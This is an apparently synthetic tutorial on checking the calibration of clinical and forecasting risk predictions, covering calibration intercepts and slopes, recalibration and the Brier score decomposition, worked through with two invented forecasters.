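# Checking whether risk predictions can be trusted: calibration slopes, Brier scores and decile plots

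## What it means for predicted risks to match what happens

A risk prediction is the probability that a person or a statistical model gives to an event, such as rain tomorrow, death within 28 days of admission, or cancer in a tumour that a surgeon has yet to remove. Calibration is the agreement between these predictions and how often the events occur. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* uses the example of weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given about a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other value the forecaster uses. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, write this condition as P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = r) = r for every r, where r is a predicted risk and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.

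### Why one outcome settles nothing

If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain and it rains, the forecast was not necessarily wrong, because a 20% chance means rain on one in five such days. A dry day would not show whether the forecast was right either. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0% or 100%.

Outcomes in a group of patients are more informative than a single patient's outcome, and how much more depends on the size of the group. If ten patients each have a true risk of 10%, none of them will have the event about one time in three, so seeing no events hardly helps to distinguish a 10% risk from a 3% risk. Among 200 such patients, there will be between 12 and 28 events about 95 times in 100. If 50 of the 200 have the event, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the 10% prediction was too low for the group as a whole.

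The true risk of a single case, meaning the actual probability of the event for that person or day, cannot be observed. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) illustrate this in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* with two imagined worlds. In one, the chance of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God decided at random, before time began, which days would have a 100% chance of rain and which would have none. The rainfall records of the two worlds look alike, so no amount of data would show an observer which world is the real one.

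A further problem is that each patient belongs to many groups at once. For a 65-year-old woman with high blood pressure, women of her age and blood pressure have one death rate, people of her weight have another, and people in her job perhaps have a third. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, pointed out that valid methods can give the same person very different risks, and questioned whether a person has a unique true risk at all. It is safer to read a predicted risk as describing people who share the same values of the predictors, the characteristics that go into the model.

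Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much predictions for the same person can differ between models. They built 59,400 models of the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them all to the same 100 women. The models differed in their type, the way the tumour was measured, the hospital that supplied the patients and the random sample of patients. Each was trained on 10,000 synthetic patients. Even so, the middle 95% of the predictions for a given woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and for one woman they spanned 99. When only the random sample varied, the average span was 4 points. The models ranked the 100 women very well as a group, so even models that perform well over a group can give very different predictions for the same person.

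Roth and his co-authors are more optimistic about such disagreements, at least when they affect many people. If two models differ substantially over a large share of a population, one can find a large group whose average predicted rates also differ between the models. Counting the events in that group shows that at least one model is wrong, and correcting it lowers its squared error. Repeating this step must eventually produce two models that nearly agree for almost everyone. Roth and his co-authors stress that the process stops when the models agree, which may be well before either is right.

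Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, advises comparing forecasts with outcomes without committing to whether true probabilities exist. In a simulation, however, predictions can be compared with true risks directly, because the researcher sets the true risk of every case and then draws each outcome at random from it. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulates patients because real data show only each patient's outcome, a 0 or a 1.

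### Ranking cases is a different skill

A model can also be judged on discrimination, which is how well it gives higher risks to cases that go on to have the event than to cases that do not. The usual measure is the c-statistic, also called AUROC. It is the share of all possible pairs of one case with the event and one without in which the case with the event has the higher predicted risk. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

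The c-statistic depends only on the order of the predictions, so it doesn't measure whether they are the right size. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its c-statistic was 0.91 among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. If every prediction were divided by 100, a woman at 80% would drop to 0.8% and a woman at 5% to 0.05%, but every pair of women would keep the same order and the c-statistic would still be 0.91. The predictions, however, would be useless. Guidance often recommends a threshold of 10% for advanced surgery, and ADNEX put 578 women at or above it, including 414 of those with cancer. After the division, no prediction could exceed 1%, so no woman would reach the threshold.

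Real models can rank patients well and still get their risks wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a comparison of two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease in 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients marginally better than QRISK2-2011, with a c-statistic of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. With treatment starting at a predicted risk of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2.

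Predictions can also be well calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. In a place where it rains exactly every other day, a forecaster who says 50% every evening is perfectly calibrated, in the sense that it rains on 50% of the days given a 50% forecast. So is a forecaster who says 0% or 100% and is always right. Dawid uses this pair to show how little overall agreement can require. The first forecaster's c-statistic is 0.5 and the second's is 1.

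### Overfitting and the need for fresh cases

Statisticians usually work with risks on the logit scale. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A risk of 10% has odds of 1/9 and a logit of −2.20, a risk of 50% has a logit of 0, and a risk of 70% has odds of 7/3 and a logit of 0.85. The same change in risk moves the logit more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 1% to 2% raises it by 0.70, while going from 50% to 51% raises it by 0.04. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies each predictor by a coefficient, adds up the results and a constant, and treats the sum as the logit of the risk.

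Researchers fit a model's coefficients to development data and check the model on validation data, which are separate cases. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues ran a simulation in which four predictors had true coefficients of 0.21, 0.37, 0.64 and 0.77. They fitted a logistic regression of exactly the right form to 100 simulated patients and got estimates of −0.12, 0.74, 0.23 and 0.59. In 10,000 new patients, the model's average predicted risk was 55%, but only 49% had the event. Its predictions were also too extreme, meaning too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk.

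This is overfitting. The fitted coefficients reflected chance features of those 100 patients as well as the real pattern, and the chance features did not recur. Checking the predictions against the development data could not have revealed this, because standard fitting methods force predictions to match outcomes there, both on average and in overall spread. Passing that check is therefore no evidence that a model's predictions will match outcomes in new patients.

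### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster and colleagues arranged the degrees of agreement between predictions and observed frequencies in a hierarchy, where each level implies those below it.

Mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large, requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall event rate. A model that predicts a 10% risk for half its patients and 50% for the other half meets this requirement if 30% of each half has the event. Its average prediction is 30%, but it underestimates the risk in the first half and overestimates it in the second.

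Weak calibration also requires that, on average, predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the overall rate. The calibration intercept and slope test this by fitting a straight line on the logit scale, so they can miss a curved relationship. The same researchers simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended non-linearly on a biomarker, then fitted a model that treated the effect as linear. The intercept and slope were perfect on those data, as the fitting method guarantees, but a flexible calibration curve showed that the predictions did not match the outcomes.

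Moderate calibration, which is what people usually mean by calibration, means that among patients with a predicted risk of 25%, one in four has the event, and likewise for every other predicted risk. If doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds some threshold, the net benefit of that policy is the number of correctly treated patients minus a penalty for each needless treatment. The hierarchy paper includes a proof that a moderately calibrated model never has a lower expected net benefit than treating everybody or treating nobody. This is not guaranteed for a model with only weak calibration.

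Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to equal the event rate for every combination of predictor values. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk for each of 200 patients, and the event occurs in 40 of the 100 women and 20 of the 100 men. The overall event rate is 60 in 200, or 30%, so the predictions are moderately calibrated. If sex is one of the predictors, they are not strongly calibrated, because the event rate is 40% for women and 20% for men.

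Strong calibration is desirable because patients want a predicted risk that fits people like them in every recorded respect. In practice it is unattainable, and even checking for it takes enormous amounts of data. The four predictors in the simulation above had three possible values each, which makes 81 combinations. With 100 validation patients, many combinations contained only one person, where the observed event rate could only be 0% or 100%. When a model was built on 10,000 patients and checked on 10,000 others, its predictions still differed from the observed rates for individual combinations. Predictions and observed rates coincided only with 10 million patients for each step. If a model includes age or blood pressure as a continuous measurement, there may be as many combinations as patients.

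A strongly calibrated model is also hard to build. Its form must be correct, including every curved effect and every interaction (a case where the effect of one predictor depends on the value of another), and its coefficients must be free of the overfitting that comes with finite samples. Errors in measuring the predictors also distort the coefficients, and may do so differently from one hospital to the next. Van Calster and colleagues, in their later overview, call the strong level "practically unachievable". Researchers can instead check calibration within a few chosen subgroups. For example, if it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is right on average, but a check of only the odd-numbered days reveals the problem because it rains on all of them or none.

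The lower levels never hold exactly in finite data either, so a study that sorts models into levels has to set tolerances. For events with a rate of 10% or 30%, Ebrahim counts a model as weakly calibrated if its average prediction is within one percentage point of the average true risk, its intercept is within 0.1 of 0, and its slope is within 0.1 of 1. These tolerances are a matter of judgement, and Ebrahim repeats the classification with all of them halved and again with all of them doubled.

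### Two forecasters

Two invented forecasters, A and B, illustrate how the checks differ. Each predicts the risk for 1,000 cases using five values, with 200 cases at each value.

| Predicted risk | Cases | Events for A | Events for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 50 (25%) | 30 (15%) |
| 30% | 200 | 80 (40%) | 34 (17%) |
| 50% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 100 (50%) |
| 70% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 166 (83%) |
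| 90% | 200 | 150 (75%) | 170 (85%) |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |

Neither A nor B is more accurate at every level of risk. Both are exactly right at 50% and wrong everywhere else. Where A predicts 10%, the event happens 25% of the time, and where it predicts 90%, the event happens 75% of the time. B is off by only 5 points at those two levels. At 30% and 70%, A is off by 10 points and B by 13. The event is hardly more common among cases B puts at 30% than among those it puts at 10%.

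Judging calibration takes more than reading down the rows of the table, and the standard checks measure different features of it. Calibration-in-the-large compares the number of events with the number the predictions imply, and the calibration slope measures whether the predictions are too extreme. The Brier score averages the squared difference between each prediction and its outcome. Its components include one for miscalibration and one for how far event rates differ between groups. Decile plots and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test group cases by predicted risk, much like the rows above, and compare predicted with observed events in each group.

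## Calibration-in-the-large and the calibration slope

The simplest measure of calibration-in-the-large is the O:E ratio, the observed number of events divided by the expected number. The expected number is the sum of the predicted risks, so ten patients at 20% and ten at 50% give 2 + 5 = 7 expected events. A ratio of 1 means the predictions were right on average, a ratio above 1 means they were too low, and a ratio below 1 means they were too high.

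Van Calster and colleagues found an O:E ratio of 1.23 for ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model. The predicted risks added up to about 353 cancers, but 434 were observed. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.17 to 1.29, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

The ratio doesn't show how to change an individual prediction. Multiplying every risk by 1.23 would turn 90% into 111%. The logit scale avoids this problem, because every number is the logit of some risk between 0 and 1. The calibration intercept is the constant to add to the logit of every prediction so that the expected number of events equals the observed number. For ADNEX it was 0.81, which raises a risk from 10% to 20%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%.

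The O:E ratio and the calibration intercept always show the same direction of error, whether predictions were too low or too high, but the same ratio can go with different intercepts. Suppose a model gives everyone a 1% risk and 2% have the event. The O:E ratio is 2 and the intercept is 0.70. If the model gives everyone a 40% risk and 80% have the event, the ratio is again 2, but the intercept is 1.79. For rare events the intercept is close to the logarithm of the O:E ratio, because the odds of a rare event nearly equal its probability.

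### The recalibration regression

The O:E ratio and the calibration intercept measure only whether predictions are right on average. Forecasters A and B from the previous section each predicted 500 events in total, and 500 occurred, so both have an O:E ratio of 1 and a calibration intercept of 0. But their predictions are wrong at every level except 50%.

To find out whether predictions are too extreme, statisticians fit a logistic regression to the validation data, with the logit of the predicted risk p as the only predictor:

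logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(p)

To estimate a and b, the software first converts each case's predicted risk to a logit. For any trial values of a and b, the formula turns that logit into a new one, which the software converts back into a risk, q. It scores the trial values by adding up ln(q) for every case that had the event and ln(1 − q) for every case that did not. This total, the log-likelihood, is higher when q is high for cases with the event and low for the rest. The estimates of a and b are the values that maximize it.

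The coefficient b is the calibration slope. If a is 0 and b is 1, the formula returns every prediction unchanged. A slope below 1, which overfitted models typically have, means event rates vary less than the predictions do, so the predictions are too extreme. A slope above 1 means the predictions are not extreme enough, and a slope of 0 means they have no linear relationship with the outcome on the logit scale.

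Forecaster A's slope is 0.50. Where A predicts 90%, the logit of the prediction is 2.20 and the logit of the event rate is 1.10, exactly half. Where A predicts 70%, the logits are 0.85 and 0.41, so the second is slightly less than half the first.

Van Calster and colleagues describe the calibration intercept as a check of the "height" of the predictions and the slope as a check of their "width". ADNEX had a slope of 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.05), so its predictions were spread out by about the right amount, although they were too low overall.

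### Two different intercepts

To estimate the calibration intercept, researchers fix b at 1 and estimate only a. In statistical software, they do this by entering logit(p) as an "offset", a term whose coefficient is fixed at 1. Unlike the intercept estimated together with b, this one measures whether predictions are right on average.

When the regression estimates both the intercept a and the slope, a is instead the logit of the event rate that the fitted line gives for a predicted risk of 50%, where logit(p) is 0. If no prediction is near 50%, a describes a point outside the data.

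Suppose a model gives a 10% risk to 500 patients and a 30% risk to another 500. The event occurs in 75 patients in the 10% group (15%) and 125 in the 30% group (25%). The predictions add up to 50 + 150 = 200 expected events, and 200 occurred, so the O:E ratio is 1 and the calibration intercept is 0. Fitting a and b together gives a slope of 0.47 and an intercept of −0.70. A reader who mistook −0.70 for the calibration intercept would wrongly conclude that the model greatly overestimated risk on average.

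The jointly fitted intercept can also be 0 when predictions are too low on average. If the event rates had been 25% and about 40%, this intercept would be 0 and the slope 0.50, but there would be about 1.6 times as many events as predicted. Both kinds of intercept are 0 for forecasters A and B, because their predictions and event rates are symmetrical around 50%.

Published accounts do mix the two up. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) fits a and b together and labels a as the measure of calibration-in-the-large. It also wrongly treats a positive value of a as a sign of over-confidence, by which it means predictions that are too high. A positive intercept raises predictions that were too low.

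Other works distinguish the calibration intercept from the intercept fitted jointly with the slope. De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, uses α with a subscript c for the calibration intercept and plain α for the jointly fitted one. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* likewise defines calibration-in-the-large by the model with the slope fixed at 1. The documentation of CalibrationCurves, a CRAN package for the statistical language R, gives both regressions. In its worked example the calibration intercept is 0.22 and the slope is 0.82, so the predictions were somewhat too low on average and also too extreme.

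*Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) describes three significance tests. The first tests whether both a is 0 and b is 1. The second tests the average by checking whether a is 0 with b held at 1. The third tests the spread by checking whether b is 1 with a set to its best-fitting value.

### What an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 require

The conditions for a = 0 and b = 1 follow from the log-likelihood. As the logit of a case's new risk q rises, that case's contribution to the log-likelihood changes at the rate y − q, where y is its outcome, 1 or 0. Raising a lifts every case's logit by the same amount, while raising b changes each case's logit in proportion to logit(p). The log-likelihood therefore changes at the rate Σ(y − q) as a rises and Σ logit(p)·(y − q) as b rises, where Σ means a sum over all cases.

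At the highest point of the log-likelihood both rates are 0. There is only one such point, provided the predictions take at least two values. With a = 0 and b = 1, q is just the original prediction p. The regression therefore returns an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 exactly when

Σ(y − p) = 0 and Σ logit(p)·(y − p) = 0.

The equation Σ(y − p) = 0 means that the number of observed events equals the number expected. When b is held at 1, this is the only condition, so the calibration intercept is 0 exactly when the O:E ratio is 1. The equation that includes logit(p) gives more weight to errors on predictions far from 50%.

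The table applies both conditions to the two forecasters. "Excess" is a row's number of events minus the number the forecaster expected, and "weighted" is the excess multiplied by the logit.

| Predicted risk | Logit | A: excess | A: weighted | B: excess | B: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | +30 | −65.9 | +10 | −22.0 |
| 30% | −0.85 | +20 | −16.9 | −26 | +22.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
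| 70% | +0.85 | −20 | −16.9 | +26 | +22.0 |
| 90% | +2.20 | −30 | −65.9 | −10 | −22.0 |
| Sum | | 0 | −165.7 | 0 | +0.1 |

Both excess columns add up to 0, so the slope is below 1 if the weighted sum is negative and above 1 if it is positive. A's weighted sum is far below 0, consistent with its slope of 0.50.

B's weighted sum is almost exactly 0, so its slope is 1.00 to two decimal places. B therefore has ideal values for the O:E ratio, both intercepts and the slope, even though its predictions are off by up to 13 points. There are 10 events too many at 10% and 26 too few at 30%, but these errors nearly cancel in the weighted sum because each event at 10% counts 2.6 times as much, since its logit is 2.6 times as far from 0.

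The regression fits a straight line on the logit scale, but B's event rates do not follow one. The logits of B's predictions are −2.20, −0.85, 0, 0.85 and 2.20, while those of the event rates are −1.73, −1.59, 0, 1.59 and 1.73. The event rates barely change as the predictions rise from 10% to 30%, climb steeply until the predictions reach 70%, and then level off. The best straight line through these points has a slope of 1, and more data with the same event rates would give the same slope.

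The two equations also explain why a logistic regression always passes these checks on its own development data. Standard fitting sets Σ(y − p) to 0, and it also sets Σ x·(y − p) to 0 for every predictor x. The logit of the predicted risk is a constant plus a weighted sum of the predictors, so Σ logit(p)·(y − p) is also 0. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) notes that the intercept and slope are therefore 0 and 1 by definition on those data.

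This holds no matter how wrong the model's form is. Van Calster and colleagues got the same result with a model that left out a strong interaction between two predictors as they did with the curved biomarker effect. Stevens and Poppe (2019), in *Validation of clinical prediction models*, add that other fitting methods, such as neural networks, may not guarantee this, so their developers have to demonstrate calibration even on the development data.

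### A slope of 1 with every risk wrong

B's predictions are at least right on average, which the slope alone does not guarantee. For example, we could take a forecaster whose predictions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% are all exactly right and add 1 to the logit of each.

| Event rate | Prediction after the shift |
|---|---|
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 90% | 96% |

Every prediction is now too high, by up to 24 percentage points. The logit of each event rate is 1 less than the logit of the new prediction, so the regression gives b = 1 and a = −1. With equal numbers of cases in each row, the O:E ratio is 0.75. The cases are in the same order as before, so the c-statistic has not changed either. A report that gave only the slope and the c-statistic would not reveal the problem.

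Whatever the original predictions were, adding a constant to every logit moves all the points and the best line through them sideways by the same distance, so the intercept changes but the slope doesn't. Multiplying every logit by a constant does change the slope. For example, doubling every logit halves it.

A shift like this can easily arise when a model is used in a new place where the event is more or less common for reasons the predictors do not capture. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* simulates this for patients who could have either of two types of event. The researchers changed the underlying rate of one type in the validation data without changing the predictors' effects. The calibration slope for that type was 1, but calibration-in-the-large was 0.55 instead of 0.

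### The dispute over the slope's name

The regression goes back to the British statistician David Cox's 1958 article "Two further applications of a model for binary regression". Stevens and Poppe traced the term "calibration slope" to this article but found that Cox did not use the word calibration in it. He called the slope a measure of "spread". If it is above 1, the probabilities "do not vary enough", and if it is below 1, they "vary too much". Stevens and Poppe could not establish the origin of the present name, but think it may come from the slope's role in recalibration, the correction of predictions for a new population.

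They want researchers to stop using the name "calibration slope", mainly because a model can have a slope of 1 and still be badly calibrated, like the shifted forecaster. They demonstrate this with six hypothetical models that all have a slope of 1, some well calibrated and some badly, and with a real equation for blood pressure. Someone who reads that a model has a "calibration slope" of 1 may well conclude that it is well calibrated, and many published studies report no other measure of calibration.

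Stevens and Poppe also point out that "calibration slope" already has a meaning in engineering and chemistry, where calibration means matching an instrument's readings to the quantity it measures. The calibration slope of a blood glucose sensor, for example, might be 8.7 nanoamperes for each extra millimole per litre of glucose. This slope has units and no target value of 1. They prefer "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread", though they concede that the current name is well established in the medical literature.

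In a 2020 conference abstract printed in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, Stevens and Poppe note that some papers class spread as calibration, others class it as discrimination, and some authors have done both. They suggest that calibration and discrimination are not a dichotomy.

The argument for keeping the name "calibration slope" depends on using the slope together with the intercept. Van Calster and colleagues define weak calibration, one level in their hierarchy, as a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. They recommend reporting the two measures in validation because, although the pair can miss curved errors, it concisely summarizes what is wrong with a model's predictions. They add that the pair may be preferable to a flexible curve in small validation samples.

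There is little disagreement about how to report the calibration slope and intercept. Stevens and Poppe's most important recommendation is never to report either one as the only measure of calibration, and Van Calster and colleagues also require both.

The algebra partly supports both sides. If predictions match event rates at every level, both equations above hold apart from chance, so the slope must be 1. A slope that clearly differs from 1 therefore proves miscalibration whatever the intercept, which is a good reason to count the slope as a calibration measure. It does not measure ranking, since doubling every logit halves the slope but leaves the c-statistic unchanged. But a slope of 1 does very little to show that predictions are well calibrated, although the name "calibration slope" suggests otherwise.

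### Correcting predictions with the fitted line

The regression can also correct predictions. Mishra and colleagues describe this as the most prominent method of recalibration. It takes the logit of the old prediction, multiplies it by the estimated b, adds the estimated a and converts the result back to a risk. A very similar method in machine learning is called Platt scaling.

The intercept in this formula must be the one fitted together with the slope. In the earlier example of 500 patients at 10% and 500 at 30%, the jointly fitted intercept of −0.70 and slope of 0.47 change the predictions to 15% and 25%, which are the actual event rates. Combining the slope of 0.47 with the calibration intercept of 0 would instead give 26% and 40%, raising the average prediction from the correct 20% to 33%.

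Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, applied the same method to Kalshi and Polymarket, two exchanges where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens. People often read the price in cents as a percentage chance. On Kalshi, the slope for political contracts was 1.83 between two days and a week before the result, so the prices were too close to 50%. If the intercept is 0, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%. For weather contracts in the last hour, the slope was 0.69, and the same calculation gives 64% for a price of 70 cents. Le warns that users must keep the intercept when it is not close to 0. With a slope of 1.83 and an intercept of −0.5, 70 cents would mean 74%.

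Guthrie and Franck (2023) stress in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* that the method works for forecasts from any source. They also point out that the corrected chance of no event is 1 minus the corrected risk, and that applying the formula directly to the chance of no event can give a different answer. For example, with an intercept of −1 and a slope of 1, a 70% chance of rain becomes 46%, so the corrected chance of a dry day is 54%. Applying the formula to the original 30% chance of a dry day would give 14%.

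Recalibration works very well for forecaster A and does nothing for forecaster B.

| Old prediction | A: corrected | A: event rate | B: corrected | B: event rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.1% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
| 30% | 39.6% | 40% | 30% | 17% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 60.4% | 60% | 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 74.9% | 75% | 90% | 85% |

A's errors lay almost exactly along a straight line on the logit scale, so correcting the intercept and slope was enough to remove them. B already had an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula returns B's predictions unchanged.

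A more flexible curve could correct B by turning 30% into 17% and 70% into 83%. According to Mishra and colleagues, however, flexible methods bring back the risk of overfitting, and some can change the order of the cases. They regard a correction that reorders cases as a new model, not a recalibration of the old one.

Recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so it cannot raise a model's c-statistic. It can still affect decisions. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its predictions moved closer to the event rates, and more women had predicted risks above the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. As a result, the model identified more of the cancers but also flagged more of the benign tumours.

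The corrected predictions need to be checked on new cases. Rerunning the regression on the data used to estimate a and b would always return an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, because the correction already maximizes the log-likelihood on those data.

A useful correction can still leave errors near the threshold for treatment, where they matter most, because the standard method fits a line to all cases, including those far from the threshold. American guidelines from 2013, for instance, recommended statins for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeded 7.5%, and a line fitted to everyone may be wrong near that figure. Mishra and colleagues proved that, if a model's event rate rises with its predictions, an order-preserving correction has the highest net benefit of any such correction exactly when it is calibrated at the threshold.

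They therefore proposed two alternatives that keep the same formula but choose a and b differently. One gives more weight to cases with event rates near the threshold. The other searches for the values of a and b that give the highest net benefit. When they recalibrated the American risk score for part of a multi-ethnic group of patients, both alternatives gave a higher estimated net benefit than existing methods. The weighted version estimates a and b less precisely, because giving less weight to cases far from the threshold amounts to using less data.

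## The Brier score and its decomposition

Forecaster B has an ideal calibration intercept and slope, although some of B's predictions are off by 13 percentage points. Neither measure shows how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, either. The Brier score depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not:

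Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Here N is the number of cases. An 80% forecast adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0, the worst is 1, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system" by stating something other than what they believed. His version adds up the squared differences for every possible outcome, so with two outcomes, rain and no rain, it is twice the modern score and runs from 0 to 2. The ten actual rain forecasts in his example scored 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale. Some recent work, such as *Calibration in Context* (2026), still uses the sum over outcomes, so readers need to know which version a paper uses before comparing its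 scores with others.

### Why honest probabilities minimize the score

Suppose the true risk of an event is q and the forecast is p. With probability q the event happens and the squared difference is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it doesn't, and the squared difference is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If the true risk is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term does not depend on the forecast. The second is 0 when the forecast equals the true risk and positive otherwise. If the true risk is 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected score of 0.21, a forecast of 50% has 0.25, and a forecast of 0% has 0.30.

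Van Calster and colleagues call a performance measure proper if the correct probabilities give the best expected value, and strictly proper if no other probabilities do as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, but the c-statistic is not, because dividing every prediction by 100 leaves it unchanged.

Squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome is essential. If the score used the absolute difference instead, a forecast p for an event with true risk q would have an expected score of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which equals q + p(1 − 2q). For any true risk below 50%, this gets smaller as p falls, so a forecaster who believed the risk was 30% would expect the best score from stating 0%. Brier wrote that his score gives no advantage to forecasters who state only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

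In this formula, a forecast that is 10 percentage points too high or too low adds only 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true risk. The other part of the expected score, q(1 − q), ranges from 0 to 0.25. Hoessly (2025) compares the two parts in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the forecaster knows it exactly in both cases, the expected score rises by 0.07, seven times as much as a 10-point error adds. A Brier score therefore depends heavily on how predictable the events are, so it is hard to interpret alone.

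### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

Brier also sorted 85 rain forecasts into five ranges and found that it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast was 80% or more. He noted that his score depends on how well the forecast probabilities match the observed frequencies and on how often the forecasts are near 0% or 100%. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy turned this observation into an exact formula.

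Put all cases with the same forecast into one group. Group k has n_k cases with the forecast P_k, and the event happens in a share r_k of them. The average squared difference within the group is r_k(1 − P_k)² + (1 − r_k)P_k². This is the expected score from above with r_k in place of q, so it equals

(P_k − r_k)² + r_k(1 − r_k).

The Brier score is the average of this over all groups, weighted by their size. Write r for the overall event rate. The r_k average to r, so the average of their squares is r² plus the average of (r_k − r)². The average of r_k(1 − r_k) is therefore r(1 − r) minus the average of (r_k − r)². Putting this together gives Murphy's decomposition:

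Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − r_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(r_k − r)² + r(1 − r)

Murphy called the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between forecasts and event rates, so despite its name a high value is bad. Resolution measures how much the groups' event rates differ from the overall rate, and a high value is good. Uncertainty is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on the forecasts.

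Forecaster A's predictions miss the event rates by 15, 10, 0, 10 and 15 points. The average squared miss is (0.0225 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.0225)/5 = 0.013. A's event rates differ from the overall rate of 50% by 25, 10, 0, 10 and 25 points, which gives a resolution of 0.029.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.013 | 0.008 |
| Resolution | 0.029 | 0.093 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.250 |
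| Brier score | 0.234 | 0.165 |

B scores much better, and almost all of the difference is in resolution. Cases that B predicts at 10% or 30% rarely have the event and cases at 70% or 90% usually do, while A's event rates stay closer to 50%. B's reliability term is above 0 because it includes the errors that cancelled out in the calibration slope.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to read the terms, based on replacing each forecast with the event rate of its group. Reliability is how much this correction improves the score. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the overall event rate, and resolution is how much the corrected forecasts improve on that score. Correcting A's predictions would lower the score from 0.234 to 0.221, while always giving the overall event rate would score 0.25. Even after a perfect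 correction, A would score worse than B does without one, because the correction does not change the groups' event rates.

Resolution does not depend on whether the predicted probabilities match the event rates. Suppose a forecaster says 10% where the event rate is 90%, and 90% where it is 10%, equally often. Resolution is 0.16, the same as if the two predictions were swapped. But reliability is 0.64 instead of 0, so the Brier score is 0.73 instead of 0.09.

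The decomposition can help show which kind of skill has changed. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, before and after practice with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated versions, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers. The average reliability term fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities, but hardly changed in the others. That group's resolution also rose by 0.010, but the gain was not clearly larger than in the other groups. These participants mainly learned from the cautious AI to make less extreme judgements.

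Every proper score has a similar decomposition. *Calibration in Context* calls the terms miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, where "discrimination" means resolution, not the c-statistic.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) adds a term for information lost when cases with different risks get the same forecast. In the earlier example of women and men who all had a predicted risk of 30%, the reliability term is 0. Forecasting their actual event rates, 40% for the women and 20% for the men, would have lowered the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20, and the extra term is this difference of 0.01. Calculating the extra term in full is as impractical as checking strong calibration.

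### The scaled Brier score

Uncertainty is the score of a "null model" that gives everyone the overall event rate. It is 0.25 if half the cases have the event, 0.09 if 10% do, and 0.0099 if 1% do. A Brier score of 0.08 would thus be excellent for an event with a rate of 50% and terrible for one with a rate of 1%. The scaled Brier score, which weather forecasters call the Brier skill score, adjusts for this:

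scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score)/(r(1 − r)) = (resolution − reliability)/uncertainty

The scaled Brier score is 1 for perfect foresight and 0 for the null model. A negative value means the predictions were worse than the null model. Forecaster A's scaled score is 0.064 and B's is 0.339.

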